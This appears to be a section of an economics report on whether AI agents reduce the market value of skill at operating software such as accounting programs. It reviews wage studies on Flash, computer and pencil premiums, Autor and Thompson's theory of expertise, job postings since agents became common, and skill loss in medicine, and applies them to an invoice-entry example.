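In *The death of a technical skill*, Horton and Tambe (2025) studied an online freelance market after Steve Jobs announced that Apple would no longer support Flash, Adobe's tools for building web applications. Demand for Flash work dropped steeply, but they found no evidence that Flash wages on the platform fell, which they attribute to how quickly developers left. Younger developers with other skills were especially quick to leave. Part of their reward for Flash work had been experience they could use in later jobs, and that experience had suddenly lost much of its expected value.

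Clerks may have fewer alternatives than developers. A clerk whose best other offer is $15 an hour would accept $18.70, so pay would fall. A steady wage is therefore weak evidence that a skill has kept its value, unless the number of people paid for it has not fallen either.

Other direct evidence on the price of skill in named products comes mostly from developers. *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026) estimates the value of software skills by linking users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the pay reported by respondents to the site's annual survey. Routine web work, such as adapting WordPress themes and handling forms, ranked near the bottom, and recent frameworks for building phone apps ranked near the top. These figures estimate what the US market would pay for the skills, not what the users actually earned. Research on the pay or certificates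 of people who operate accounting programs would be closer to the invoice job, but none seems to cover the period since agents became widespread.

### Computers, pencils and pay

Economists faced a similar question when computers spread through offices in the 1980s. Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that US workers who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar workers who didn't. In 1989 the raw difference was 38%. It fell to about 21% when Krueger controlled for education, experience and other characteristics, to 14% when he also controlled for broad occupation, and to 11% when he added industry. He tentatively concluded that computer skills were a cause of the higher pay.

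Some of Krueger's own results suggest caution. Email had the highest premium of any computer task, probably because senior executives often used it, as he noted. Bookkeeping on a computer paid slightly less than the average computer task. The overall premium for using a computer was also implausibly large for what people had to learn. In the 1989 estimates that control for education but not occupation, using a computer added about as much to pay as two and a half years of schooling.

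*The returns to computer use revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) repeated the analysis with three German surveys, conducted between 1979 and 1992, that also covered other tools. Each survey included almost 30,000 workers. The table gives the difference in pay between users of each tool and similar non-users, with the range across the surveys.

| Used at work | Difference in pay |
|---|---|
| Computer | 11% to 17% |
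| Telephone | 12% to 14% |
| Pen or pencil | 11% to 13% |
| Calculator | 9% to 13% |
| A chair (mostly sitting) | About 10% |
| Hand tools such as hammers | About −10% |

People who write, telephone and sit at work tend to have office jobs, which pay better, and they may also have abilities that a survey doesn't measure. These differences explain the 12% pay premium associated with pencil use more plausibly than skill with a pencil does. DiNardo and Pischke imagine a research assistant who mistakenly gives an economist the data on pencils instead of computers, and they doubt that the economist could tell from the wage estimates alone. Comparing people within narrow occupations reduced the premiums to between a third and a half of their original size.

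The 1979 survey also asked people whether they knew how to use a computer. About two thirds of those who did had jobs in which they didn't use one, yet knowing how to use a computer was associated with higher pay about as strongly as using one at work. This could be because employers have to compete for people with a scarce skill, which raises their pay even in jobs that don't use it. Or it could be because people who taught themselves computing in the 1970s were unusually enterprising and would have earned more anyway.

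Studies that followed the same workers over time disagreed about how much using a computer raised pay. According to DiNardo and Pischke, a French study found a premium of 7% when it compared computer users with other workers, but less than 1% when it followed workers who started using a computer. A British study found that about two thirds of the premium remained when it followed the same workers. DiNardo and Pischke did not claim to have shown that computers had no effect on pay.

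Stephany and Teutloff (2023), in *What is the Price of a Skill?*, valued 962 skills using data on US freelancers and found that AI skills raised pay by 21% on average. These were skills for building AI systems, such as programming and data analysis, so the figure is weak evidence of what the skill of instructing an agent is worth. They also found, more relevantly here, that a skill's value depends on which other skills a worker can combine it with. On that view, knowing an accounting program is worth more to someone who also knows bookkeeping.

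### When losing a task raises pay

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) offers a theory of when automation raises the pay of the people whose tasks it takes over. The theory treats an occupation as a bundle of tasks that need different levels of expertise, and assumes that each worker must be able to do every task that remains. If automation removes the easier tasks, the remaining work requires more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify for it, so pay rises and employment falls. Removing the hardest tasks lets more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

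Their main example includes the occupation in this report's invoice job. Computers took over routine work from both bookkeeping clerks and stock clerks between 1980 and 2018, but the results were opposite:

| US occupation | Employment, 1980 to 2018 | Average real hourly pay, 1980 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million to 1.11 million | $13.07 to $18.17 |
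| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million to 1.48 million | $14.30 to $12.43 |

Computers mostly took over basic recording from bookkeeping clerks, who were left with problems that required training. Stock clerks instead lost their more expert tasks, such as checking prices and quantities against rules, and were left counting goods and stocking shelves.

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern beyond these two occupations when they compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 for 303 occupations. They treated a task as more expert if its description used rare words specific to a particular field. When an occupation lost inexpert tasks, its relative pay tended to rise and its employment to fall, and the reverse tended to happen when it lost expert tasks.

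The theory predicts that agents will affect two people with the same operating skill differently. Operating the program is the easy part of a trained bookkeeper's job. When an agent takes it over, the bookkeeper is left mostly with tax treatment, disputed invoices and errors, which fewer people can handle. But for a temp whose only special qualification is knowing the program, operating it is the expert part of the job. Once an agent does that, almost anyone can do the rest, so pay should fall.

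There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this prediction. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also fall because each clerk gets more done and demand for their work runs out. Bookkeeping clerks' average wage might have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left. The theory also assumes the remaining tasks stay within the occupation. If a manager writes the instruction and an outside accountant checks the ledger, the bookkeeper may not get the better-paid part of the old job.

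### Job postings since agents became common

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, November 2026) provides the broadest evidence so far on agents and hiring. It uses 34.8 million US job postings from 1,784 groups of companies listed on the stock market, along with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. In the OpenRouter data, the share of tokens that went to responses ending in a call to another program rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

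The researchers inferred each company's exposure to agents from its share price, without observing whether the company used them. A company counted as more exposed if its shares tended to rise when weekly growth in agents' token use was higher, after allowing for the stock market as a whole. The researchers then tested whether this exposure predicted how many jobs the company later advertised.

Postings grew 2.11% less over the next six months, and 3.20% less over nine months, at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. In a separate comparison, more exposed companies showed no significant difference in posting growth before the release of Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025, but their postings grew 4.73% less per standard deviation of exposure over the six months after it.

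The effect after the release was concentrated in less senior jobs:

| Type of job | Change in posting growth over six months, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Non-senior | −4.54% |
| Senior | −0.39% (not significant) |
| Requires up to five years' experience | −4.87% |
| Requires six or more years' experience | +1.49% (not significant) |

Advertised wages did not fall. The estimates were slightly positive, but mostly not significant once the researchers allowed for industry and company characteristics.

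This is good evidence that investors' views of agents predict hiring, but it can't isolate the value of operating skill. A company's exposure might reflect its own use of agents, its competitors' use, or investors' expectations about both. A junior accountant's job also combines operating, specifying and checking, so if the posting disappears, we can't tell which of them the company stopped needing. The researchers studied the release of a tool for programmers, whose work differs from entering invoices.

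A change in the mix of jobs can also mask a fall in pay. Suppose a company advertises two junior jobs at $40,000 and one senior job at $80,000, for an average of about $53,000. If it drops one of the junior jobs, the average rises to $60,000, although no job pays more than before. Pay for some junior work could therefore have fallen even though average wages did not. The Flash study also suggests that average wages would not fall if workers simply moved elsewhere.

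Payroll data show a similar pattern among younger workers. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reviews such evidence and cites figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues showing that, by June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. Employers adjusted mainly through hiring, and pay differed little. Young workers lost the most ground in jobs that relied on knowledge people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which includes much operating skill. The OECD and the European Central Bank are more cautious and attribute most of the recent weakness in youth employment to other causes.

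### Which skill becomes scarce

One common view is that if an agent can operate any program, the valuable skill becomes specifying what you want, because the result depends on how well you do it. Clearer instructions did raise agents' success rates in the tests described earlier. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings of 844 work tasks from 1,500 workers and a panel of AI experts, and these also suggest a shift from analysing information towards organizing work and dealing with people. But the ratings are judgements about how much human involvement tasks need, so they don't show that pay has changed. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) provides some historical support, finding that new kinds of work have tended to create new expertise that earns a premium.

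A written specification is easy to copy. Programmers already share "skill files", which tell an agent when and how to carry out a task. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026) analysed about 888,000 files that described distinct work tasks, drawn from 3.8 million skill files in public GitHub repositories. If someone publishes a good instruction for entering supplier invoices, thousands of offices can use it for free. As DiNardo and Pischke argued about computers, a competitive market rewards "only skills that are scarce". The parts of the invoice instruction that nobody outside the office could write, such as which invoices are in dispute, are likely to keep their value.

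Lee and colleagues also compared the files with the tasks of 748 occupations. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, the better-paid ones matched the files more closely, but among those that require a master's degree or more, the better-paid ones matched less closely. The researchers suggest that the best-paid professional work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals may choose not to write it down. Difficulty in specifying the work would favour people who can do so, while a choice not to write it down would mean that some professionals are protecting the scarcity of what they know. The data are consistent with both explanations, and people who publish files on GitHub are not typical workers.

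A different view is that operating skill stays necessary because people need it for checking. This view builds on the irony of automation described earlier for operators of industrial plants. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that taking over requires more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong. Even an operator who only monitors has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

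The argument partly applies to invoices. The review procedure recommended earlier requires someone to filter bills by account, open the change log and find the total for each supplier without the agent. That takes some operating skill, though less than entering the bills. Recognizing a wrong tax code takes bookkeeping knowledge. Similarly, advanced programmers found far more hidden defects than beginners in the experiment described earlier. But an office rarely has to take over within seconds. If the agent fails halfway through a batch of drafts, the worker can spend an hour relearning the program, which a plant operator can't do in an emergency.

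Some of the best evidence that people lose skills comes from medicine. Catrinescu describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies in four Polish centres. In examinations done without AI, doctors found a precancerous growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI assistance entered routine use and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes between the two periods could explain some of the fall. Finding growths is closer to checking work than to operating software, so the result is more worrying for reviewers than for people who forget how to operate a program.

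Pay may not fall as soon as a job requires less skill. Bainbridge observed that operators whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring sometimes insisted on high pay as the last sign of a status that the work no longer justified.

A third view is that delegation is worth most to people who never had the skill. The owner of a small firm might need five hours to enter the invoices by hand. At $40 an hour, and with the same number of errors as a trained clerk, that would cost $210. Delegating without a review would cost $49, saving the owner $161, compared with $43 for the clerk. Experiments with AI assistants support the general idea. In one that Catrinescu cites, the productivity of customer-support staff rose by 14% on average and by 34% among the least experienced. However, those workers still handled each conversation themselves, and someone who delegates a whole job may not notice when it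 goes wrong. The people who gain most from not having to operate the program may therefore be the least able to check the result.

These views are compatible because they concern different people. An owner can gain access to a program while a specialist in that program loses income and a good bookkeeper becomes more valuable. Of the three skills in the invoice example, checking would most plausibly command a higher price, because it requires knowledge that most people lack and must be repeated for every batch, whereas a written instruction can be reused. Better automatic checks would reduce the value of this skill, just as better agents reduce the value of operating skill.

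Training in a particular program is a riskier investment. Peterson (2025), in *Training for Obsolescence?*, had 20 educators rate how much AI would help to teach various skills, and had a language model rank the same skills by how easily AI could replace them at work. The two rankings were moderately correlated (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Skills with fixed procedures and checkable answers scored high on both. The survey was small and measured expectations, but a course on operating an accounting program could plausibly become cheaper to teach just as the skill loses its market value.

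Entering a few invoices by hand each month, as suggested earlier, may still be worth the cost as a way for the worker to stay good at checking. Entering five of the 40 takes 15 minutes and costs $10. Suppose this keeps the share of errors that the worker finds at 40%, when it would otherwise fall to 30% (an invented effect). The practice then prevents about 0.08 missed errors per batch, which saves less than $4 if a missed error costs $50, but about $16 if it costs $202.
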